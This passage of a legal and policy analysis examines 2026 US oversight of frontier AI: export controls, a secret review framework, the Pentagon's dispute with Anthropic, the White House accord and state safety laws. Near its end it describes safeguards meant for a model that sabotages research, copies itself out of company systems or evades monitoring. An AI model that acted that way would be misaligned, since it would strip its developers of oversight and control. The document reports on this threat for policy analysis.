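To challenge the framework under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company would need to identify an agency that issued it. The Act covers the three departments that the president told to design the framework, but not the president, so nobody can use it against the executive order itself. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) also helps run the program, and courts do not treat White House staff who only advise the president as an agency. Because several offices share the review, the government can more easily argue that the company has sued the wrong one.

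The framework probably counts as a rule in the very broad sense that the GAO applied to the leveraged lending guidance, because it sets out how agencies will treat future models. A member of Congress could ask the GAO whether the agencies should have submitted the framework to Congress, although the GAO would need to see the text. The June 12 letter dealt with only one company and two models, so a court would probably treat it as an order, which does not require notice and comment.

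The letter was plainly final, since it took effect at once and exporting something without a required license can be a crime. The framework seems to have been complete enough for companies to agree to it, although Forlini described the version they discussed as a draft. Its legal consequences are harder to show, since a developer that declines a review breaks no known law. Under Judge Kavanaugh's approach to the mining guidance, that could end the case. Judge Randolph's test of practical effect would also let a court consider whether developers have any real choice.

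There is some evidence that developers do not treat the review as voluntary. OpenAI held back a finished product because officials asked it to. The government has acknowledged sending AI developers messages between June 25 and September 17 that identified trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest message came five weeks before the framework, so officials were choosing who could use new models before they had finished writing the terms. In July, the Congressional Research Service suggested that lawmakers consider how the suspension of Anthropic's model might affect other companies' compliance.

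But there is no well-documented case of a developer refusing a review and suffering for it. BIS wrote to Anthropic seven weeks before the date on the framework, so it could not have been punishing the company for rejecting those terms. Developers also have their own reasons to cooperate, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2024. OSHA had put its threat in writing, whereas an AI developer has to guess what would happen if it refused. That uncertainty may secure cooperation just as effectively as a written threat, but it makes coercion much harder to prove. *Vullo* also covers only pressure aimed at speech.

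Developers could show the clearest injury in court, but they have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the officials who will review their next model. A software company that did not become a trusted partner might sue over a rival's head start, if it could find out who the partners are. A member of the public who thinks the review is too weak would probably lack standing to challenge it.

### Whether using a model is an export

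The June letter depended on the theory that letting a foreigner use an AI model amounts to exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this theory. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only answers to their questions, not the model's code, architecture or weights (the numbers it learned in training).

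BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But a programmer can also laboriously reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, and the regulations exclude that version from deemed exports.

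The letter had other weaknesses. It cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals and did not identify any such use. Commerce also cited its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, which fits better, but the question of whether anything was exported remains.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that some individual answers could count as controlled technology, such as those containing information needed to develop a controlled item. The letter instead applied to the models as a whole. Commerce might have had a stronger case for restricting foreign employees with access to the weights, since handing over weights is probably a release of technology.

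### Obstacles to challenging the letter

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with Canadian developers, sued the government over the letter on June 23 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Legion argues that neither the export-control statute nor the regulations treat online access to a model as a release, and that the models are informational materials, which Congress has shielded from some economic sanctions. The letter barred Legion's Canadian developers from using the models unless they were permanent US residents. Legion's American staff lost access because Anthropic shut the models off for everyone, so the government could argue that Anthropic caused that part of the harm.

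The export-control statute is a bigger problem for Legion. 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts functions exercised under that law from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. Legion therefore cannot use the arguments that defeated EPA's monitoring guidance, or even make the government show that its decision was reasonable. It can still bring constitutional claims and argue that officials clearly exceeded their powers.

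The second kind of claim rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company made this kind of claim after Commerce restricted exports to it over alleged forced labor. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the restrictions because the company had not shown a clear violation of the statute. Even if Legion has the better reading of "release", it could lose if a judge thinks Commerce's reading is arguable.

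The voluntary framework does not rest on the export-control statute, so § 4821 should not protect it. The government could instead invoke the Administrative Procedure Act's exemption from notice and comment for military and foreign affairs functions. The NSA's classified tests may well qualify, but choosing which American banks or hospitals get a new model early is less obviously a military function. Even if the whole framework qualified, the exemption would only excuse the government from inviting comments and would not stop a court from reviewing the framework on other grounds.

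Legion's case may also be moot, meaning that a court has nothing left to remedy. The controls lasted 18 days, and BIS lifted them a week after Legion sued. But withdrawing a challenged action does not always end a case. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took a man off the No Fly List while he was suing over his placement on it. The Supreme Court unanimously let him continue because the government had not shown that it would not put him back. Legion could make the same argument, since Commerce could send another letter. Protect Democracy's brief of September 1 cited only Legion's complaint, which suggests that the court had not yet ruled.

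### The lawsuit over the secret framework

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) avoids the problem of standing because anyone can request a federal agency's records and sue if the agency refuses. On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework, the names of participants and the legal basis. It sued on September 1, arguing that the records would be of little use if they arrived months later and pointing out that new models were already going through the review (Protect Democracy, 2026).

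The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30 it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny describes the government's index of them:

| Record | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|
| The seven-page framework of July 31 | National security (Exemption 1), another statute (3), internal deliberation and other privileges (5) |
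| A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated May 24 | Exemption 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners, 46 pages | Exemptions 1 and 3, and confidential business information (4) |

The government's case for withholding is strongest for the messages. It says the names in them come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted for national security purposes. The draft order is a fairly typical privileged document, since it includes discussions with government lawyers. But it is the only record the government identified about the program's legal authority, so unless the search missed something, there may be no separate document explaining which law supports the framework.

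The framework itself is harder to withhold as internal deliberation. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court considered memos in which National Labor Relations Board lawyers explained whether to bring cases against employers and unions. The Court ordered the release of memos that closed a case, because they were final decisions and therefore part of the agency's "working law", but protected memos that started a case, because they were preparation for litigation. This doctrine lets an agency keep its debates private but not the rules it applies, and a framework that officials have finished, shown to companies and started using looks much more like one of those rules than part of a debate.

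The government also claims the presidential communications privilege, which can protect final documents. But in 2013, a Washington judge refused to apply it to a presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated widely among agencies. She warned that the government's position would allow governance by "secret law".

Even if Protect Democracy wins on this point, the government could still withhold the framework under Exemption 1, because the working-law doctrine only overcomes Exemption 5. To use Exemption 1, the government must show that the framework is properly classified. The executive order mentioned classification only for the benchmarking. In August, an unnamed official explaining to Axios why the White House would not "broadcast" the framework implied that it was unclassified. But officials may have classified it since, and judges usually defer to them about the dangers of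 disclosure.

The government's argument under Exemption 3 seems weaker. It relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, but the government wrote the framework itself.

No court was known to have ruled on these exemptions by early November. The White House showed the framework to the largest AI developers, so they know the terms that apply to them, unlike the men detained under a secret policy in *Lumba*. The secrecy mainly hurts smaller developers that were not invited, companies that want to become trusted partners, and the public.

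### How courts reviewed the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic

Judges have already considered a more open attempt to pressure an AI developer. In fall 2025, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services.

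Anthropic refused publicly. On February 27 the president told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Anthropic sued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly every claim (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

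The government had conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. It argued that he could not have meant what he wrote on social media, so the court should not treat the ban as final. Lin replied that the test of finality is "pragmatic", and that Hegseth, as head of the department, had announced a settled position and demanded immediate compliance. The department could also enforce the ban by "quietly declining" to sign new contracts with companies that ignored it. A developer could make a similar argument if an official asked it to delay a model and the government had other ways to hurt its business.

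Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. A four-page memo justifying the supply-chain label cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The label was meant for adversaries who might secretly sabotage military systems, and Lin saw no reason to suspect Anthropic of that. She held that the company should have received notice and a chance to respond, because the government had shown no urgency.

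Lin's reasoning on notice might have helped Anthropic against the ninety-minute deadline in June. But she accepted that officials may act first in a real emergency, and the government could argue that a dangerous flaw in a newly released model is such an emergency. The June case would also lack the angry public statements that made retaliation easy to prove in February, since officials who quietly ask a developer to wait seldom explain their motives in writing.

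The ruling permanently blocked the label but left the department free to choose another AI supplier, MeriTalk noted. Four weeks later, on September 25, a divided D.C. Circuit panel ruled against Anthropic in a related case over its exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. That case fell under a different statute and went straight to the D.C. Circuit. The panel held that the secretary "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

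The D.C. Circuit had refused months earlier to suspend the exclusion, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, warning that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government's appeal against an earlier order by Lin had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

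Because the statutes differ, the D.C. Circuit's decision does not directly overturn Lin's. But it matters more for the review of frontier models, since Legion and Protect Democracy both sued in Washington, where trial judges have to follow the D.C. Circuit.

### The case for speed and secrecy

The government has good reasons to test models before release and to do it quickly. If a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws, attackers get the same ability on the day it comes out, so defenders need time to patch their systems first. Notice-and-comment rulemaking could take longer than the useful life of the model that prompted the rule. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a critic of the draft order, pointed to a three-month period in which developers released six models.

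Some secrecy also makes sense. If the NSA published its benchmark, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the United States most. Publishing a list of trusted partners would reveal which hospitals and banks lack early access.

In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein supported a voluntary review because they thought the government would otherwise get access to models through private deals that the former White House adviser Dean Ball called "opaque and essentially lawless". They also admitted that a classified benchmark and a say over trusted partners would let officials favor some companies over others. Keeping the framework secret preserves much of the opacity they hoped a formal process would remove.

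Critics think the review has already become the licensing system Sacks feared. The Center for American Progress calls it "voluntary" in name only in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and Conner (2026) also describes it as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*. Protect Democracy argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

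This is plausible for the largest closed developers, but the public evidence does not yet prove it. Open models are reportedly exempt, and nobody has shown that the government would block a release if the company declined the review. If the critics are right, developers are in some ways worse off than under an actual licensing law, which would normally give them published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal.

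The government could answer much of this criticism by publishing who conducts the review, how a company becomes a trusted partner and what happens to a developer that refuses. It could do this without revealing the benchmark or any company's customers.

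## The White House accord of September 2026

The White House kept its review framework secret, but President Trump posted his next agreement with AI developers on social media the day he signed it. On September 29, 2026, he and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to check their own safety controls and bring in outside auditors. The document sets no penalty and names no enforcer, so anyone who wants to hold a company to it has to rely on a more general law.

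### What the companies signed

Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of oversight:

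1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they are supposed to stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
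4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards.

Journalists disagreed about how firm the agreement was. Webindia123 wrote that it "mandates" the steps, while The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) used "asked" and "urged", which are closer to "should" than to "must". The signatories made their clearest promise at the end, where they wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Just before that, they wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This wording does not oblige anyone to support a bill, and earlier the same day Trump had promised not to back guardrails or other restrictions on AI.

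The third layer is weaker than it looks because the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer built a filter to catch half of all dangerous requests and it caught half, an auditor could truthfully give it a clean report. Specialists have proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits, with each level giving more confidence in the findings, but the signatories did not commit to a level.

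Rugaber and colleagues also point out that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. Anthropic's policy, for example, provides for a yearly outside check on whether the company followed its procedures.

### A "morally binding" agreement

Trump said the accord would be "morally binding", Rugaber and colleagues reported. He also called it "almost like a constitution", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He said he might set up a board of about ten people to police AI safety and would soon name an official to oversee the agreement. Amodei was more guarded and told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

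Zuckerberg defended the layers of auditing as a way to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute called the agreement "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took the agreement as a sign that the United States would stick with self-regulation.

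*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

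The most specific criticism came from auditors. The agreement names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted. In November, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), called for rules to keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, and established auditors may gain from rules that keep out cheaper rivals. But their concern is reasonable, because an auditor whom a developer chooses and pays may lose the client by finding too much. Congress faced a similar problem after the Enron accounting scandal, and in 2002 it created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies.

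### The record of earlier pledges

Five of the six companies had made similar promises to President Biden. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI never joined. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 commitments, are not part of the 2026 accord.

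The 2023 commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, both internally and with outsiders, and protecting model weights from theft, but their coverage had large gaps. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited the first group's commitments to models more powerful than any already on the market, and its *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) limited the second group's to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies intended both sets to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Nobody specified which regulations would count, so a company could now argue that California's or Europe's laws have ended its commitments. O'Brien and Miller pointed out in 2023 that the companies had not settled who would audit them or hold them accountable, and Desai made much the same complaint three years later.

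In May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The text published by the AI Seoul Summit (2024) makes companies "accountable" for safe development, but mainly through their internal governance. The 2026 signatories gave the board of directors a clearer role, but they set no thresholds and did not promise to stop developing or deploying a model.

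In 2025 researchers scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments on what they had publicly done to keep them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 53%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. The researchers could credit only what was public, so a company that guards its weights well without describing how would also score zero. The study is therefore only weak evidence that companies broke their commitments, though it is good evidence that outsiders often can't tell whether they kept them.

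Google and UK lawmakers disagreed over whether the company's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro broke its Seoul commitments. Google released the model to the public on March 25, 2025, and published a short safety document about three weeks later. It explained the delay by calling the release "experimental". That August, 60 members of the UK Parliament signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be transparent. The lawmakers argued that a model anyone can use has been deployed, whatever its label, and asked for safety reports on a fixed timetable. Google said that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

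The lawmakers had the better argument about deployment, since a public experiment exposes people to the same risks as any other release. But the Seoul text set no deadline for publishing test results, and it let companies withhold sensitive information. The lawmakers had no tribunal to take the question to, so Google's own reading of its promise stood.

### Contract and reliance

Someone who wanted to enforce the 2026 accord might first try contract law. A contract normally requires consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something to get something from the other. The companies promised controls and audits, but the published wording contains no promise from the government in return. Trump spoke warmly about data centers that day, but nothing suggests that he offered his support in exchange for audits.

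The companies' promises to each other might count as the exchange that a contract requires. A judge would still have to find that the companies meant to create legal duties, and the president's phrase "morally binding" suggests that they did not. The terms must also be definite enough to enforce, and "robust internal controls" is open to many readings.

A member of the public would also face the problem raised by *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928). A water company had agreed with a city to supply its fire hydrants, and a warehouse burned down, allegedly because the company let the water pressure fall too low. New York's highest court held that the warehouse's owner could not sue on the contract because the company had not agreed to pay each resident's losses if the supply failed, even though the city had arranged it for everyone's benefit. The same reasoning could apply to the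 accord, which the president signed on behalf of an even larger public.

Promissory estoppel can make up for a missing exchange. A court may enforce a promise if the person who made it should have expected others to rely on it, someone did, and only enforcement would prevent an injustice. In *Feinberg v. Pfeiffer Co.* (1959), a Missouri company promised Anna Feinberg, who had worked there for 37 years, $200 a month for life whenever she chose to retire. She retired about eighteen months later, and after several years the company cut her payments in half. An appeals court held that her work could not count as consideration because she had done it before the company made the promise. But she had given up a paid job because of the promise, so the company had to keep paying in full.

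It is hard to find anyone in Feinberg's position under the accord. The best candidate might be a hospital that chose one developer's model over another's because the developer had promised independent audits. The hospital would have to show that it reasonably relied on the promise and lost something as a result. The developer would ask why a hospital that cared so much about audits had not required them in its purchase agreement.

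Future customers would do well to write safety commitments into their contracts. A hospital whose contract requires an independent auditor to test the model every year has paid for that promise and can sue if the developer breaks it. Government agencies could do the same when they buy AI, much as NIST's cybersecurity advice spread to private suppliers through government contracts.

### When a broken pledge is deception

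Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would matter to their choices. It does not need to prove that the company made a contract or that a particular person relied on its promise. The accord's signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, so they would struggle to argue that the promise was never meant for consumers.

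The FTC has already brought a case based partly on a voluntary industry code. Advertisers use cookies, small files that let a website recognize a browser, to follow people from site to site. Apple's Safari browser normally blocked cookies from advertising networks, and Google told Safari users that this default setting had the same effect as opting out of its tracking. But Safari made an exception for users who submitted a form to a website. Google's code submitted an invisible form on the user's behalf and placed a cookie, which let Safari accept Google's other advertising cookies.

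In August 2012 the FTC accused Google of three misrepresentations. Google had told Safari users that it would not place tracking cookies on their browsers, and that it would not use information from such cookies to target ads at them. It had also said that it followed the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose members had to disclose how they collected and used data. The FTC alleged that the undisclosed tracking made this claim false too. Membership in the group was voluntary, and the FTC objected to Google's false claim of compliance rather than enforcing the code as if it were a law.

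Google paid $22.5 million to settle without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC could demand a penalty because Google was already under a 2011 order, which settled privacy charges over Buzz, its short-lived social network. In that order Google agreed not to misrepresent its privacy practices or its adherence to privacy, security and other compliance programs. A company can owe a civil penalty for each violation of an FTC order, but usually owes none for deceiving consumers for the first time. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ended the FTC's main way of recovering consumers' money in court. The settlement was tiny next to Google's revenue of almost $38 billion the year before the settlement.

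A developer that falsely advertised independent audits would therefore usually face an order to stop, and would risk a penalty only if it broke that order. Google may be an exception, because the 2011 order lasts at least twenty years and its language on compliance programs is broad enough to cover government-sponsored ones. If Google falsely claimed to have the accord's audits, the FTC could argue that the company had broken the order and seek a penalty at once. Google would reply that the order is about privacy and that a one-page pledge is not a compliance program, and Google might well win.

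As in investor fraud cases, a false statement about the present is easier to challenge in court than a broken promise about the future. The companies therefore face more legal risk from later announcements that an auditor has tested their controls than from the accord itself.

Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, so the agency must choose to bring a case. The president who signed the accord also picks the agency's chair. State attorneys general can act under state consumer laws, and investors may have claims like those BP faced.

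### The antitrust risk of promising together

Eleven days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. They alleged that the companies' leaders had publicly supported slowing AI development and that this amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

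Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the subscribers have to show an agreement. Competitors often act alike because they face the same circumstances, so the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. Several executives who publicly worry about the same danger might only be reacting to the same circumstances. Companies are also generally allowed to lobby together for regulation, even regulation that would reduce competition. The subscribers' case would be much stronger with private messages in which each company offered to slow down if the others did.

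If there was an agreement, the companies could not count on safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. A court could reject a safety defense for the same reason if AI developers agreed to hold back better models.

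The president's signature would not protect the companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up gasoline prices argued that federal officials had known about and allowed their buying program. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because only Congress could decide how companies obtain it.

The accord looks much legally safer than a joint slowdown. A company that hires an auditor can still decide when to release its models and what to charge, and courts often accept shared safety standards that leave companies free to compete. The regular meetings on standards are riskier. If the companies agreed there on how long to test a model before release, a plaintiff could call that an agreement to delay products. The companies' lawyers will probably want an agenda and a careful record for every meeting.

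Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help, but it would not stop private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers from suing.

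### The pledges of November 2026

A company avoids most of this risk by slowing down on its own, because the Sherman Act's ban on anticompetitive agreements does not cover unilateral decisions. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

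These pledges are far more precise than the accord. An investigator with access to Anthropic's records could check whether training started before January, but people could reasonably disagree about whether its controls are "robust". However, Anthropic can change its mind, and acting alone limits what it can achieve. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

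On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits on how far their models may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the labs would raise the limits over time. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to cooperate but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game.

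OpenAI's proposal could slow the whole industry, which Anthropic cannot do alone, but it would also require competitors to agree to limit how good their products are. Such an agreement would be much closer to what the chatbot subscribers alleged than anything in the accord. The labs could largely avoid the problem by persuading Congress to set the limits, because they would then be obeying a law instead of a private agreement.

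## California's SB 53 and the duty to follow a published framework

The White House accord relied on each company to keep its word. A year earlier, California had passed SB 53, which lets each large AI developer write its own safety framework but makes violating that framework unlawful. The act took effect on January 1, 2026. Within six weeks, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the act.

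### What the statute requires

Most of the act applies only to developers above its thresholds of 10²⁶ computing operations, including fine-tuning, and $500 million in revenue, including that of affiliates.

The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of these companies to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using a model internally.

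A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

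A company must review its framework at least once a year. It may change the framework at any time without anyone's approval, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The act does not specify which version binds the company during those 30 days. A company that relied on an unpublished change to excuse a breach of its published framework would be in much the same position as the British officials in *Lumba*, and a court might be just as unsympathetic.

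The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages it, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. The act has no such exemption for failing to follow the framework.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and its size depends on how serious the violation was. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The act does not specify how to count violations, so a company that skipped a required safeguard for a month might have committed one violation or thirty. This part of the act also does not expressly let a court order a company to stop a violation.

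Outsiders can rarely see whether a company is following its framework, so the attorney general will often depend on insiders. The act protects employees who work on serious safety incidents if they report a violation, and lets them sue an employer that retaliates.

### What changed and what did not

Before 2026, someone who wanted to enforce a company's framework had to rely on a more general law. BP's investors had to prove intent and loss, and Anna Feinberg had to show that she had given up her job because of her employer's promise. Under SB 53, California's attorney general has to show only that the company did not do something its framework required.

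But the state did not decide what the framework should require. In 2024 the legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, but the governor vetoed it. An analysis for the California State Assembly called an early draft of SB 53 "light-touch" and noted that it set no particular standards for companies' plans.

Suppose one developer promises to have an outside laboratory test every model for hacking ability, and another promises only to consider it. If neither hires a laboratory, only the first has broken the law, although the public is no safer with the second. The attorney general could argue that an almost empty framework does not comply with the act, but a company that addressed all ten subjects in cautious language would have a good defense. SB 53 therefore does little about the vague phrases that Stelling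 and colleagues found in many frameworks.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard set by the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the ban. Its central duty uses the wording of California's SB 53, requiring developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework.

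Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It imposes the same duty and adds a yearly independent audit, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini says is the first that any US state has required of AI developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow a framework begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
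| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking a framework. Of the three framework duties, only California's is in force in December 2026.

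New York gives a regulator more power than California does. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may write rules to carry out the act and consider further reporting requirements. New York also expects a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, whereas California asks only how the company "approaches" it. If the office took "in detail" seriously, it could push companies toward firmer commitments without choosing the commitments itself.

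The Illinois audit meets some of the objections that auditors raised to the White House accord. Under the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports any material deviation. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

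The Illinois auditors, like the accord's, will check companies only against what *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls "their own standards", however weak those standards are.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

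The dispute concerns one entry in a table of safeguards in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. If a model has High cyber capability, OpenAI is to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The entry contains no further condition. These safeguards protect against the model itself, in case it tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems.

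In the neighboring column of the table, which describes the dangers, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around its monitoring could undermine the company's control of other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it.

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, that it had "recently realized" the wording of its framework was ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that it would clarify this in future versions. It also said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

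The Midas Project seems to have the better reading of the text. OpenAI's reading fits the table's purpose, since a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to get away with sabotage. But the column that lists what OpenAI must do includes no condition about how long a model can act alone, and OpenAI conceded that its wording could give the impression that the safeguards applied to any High model. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

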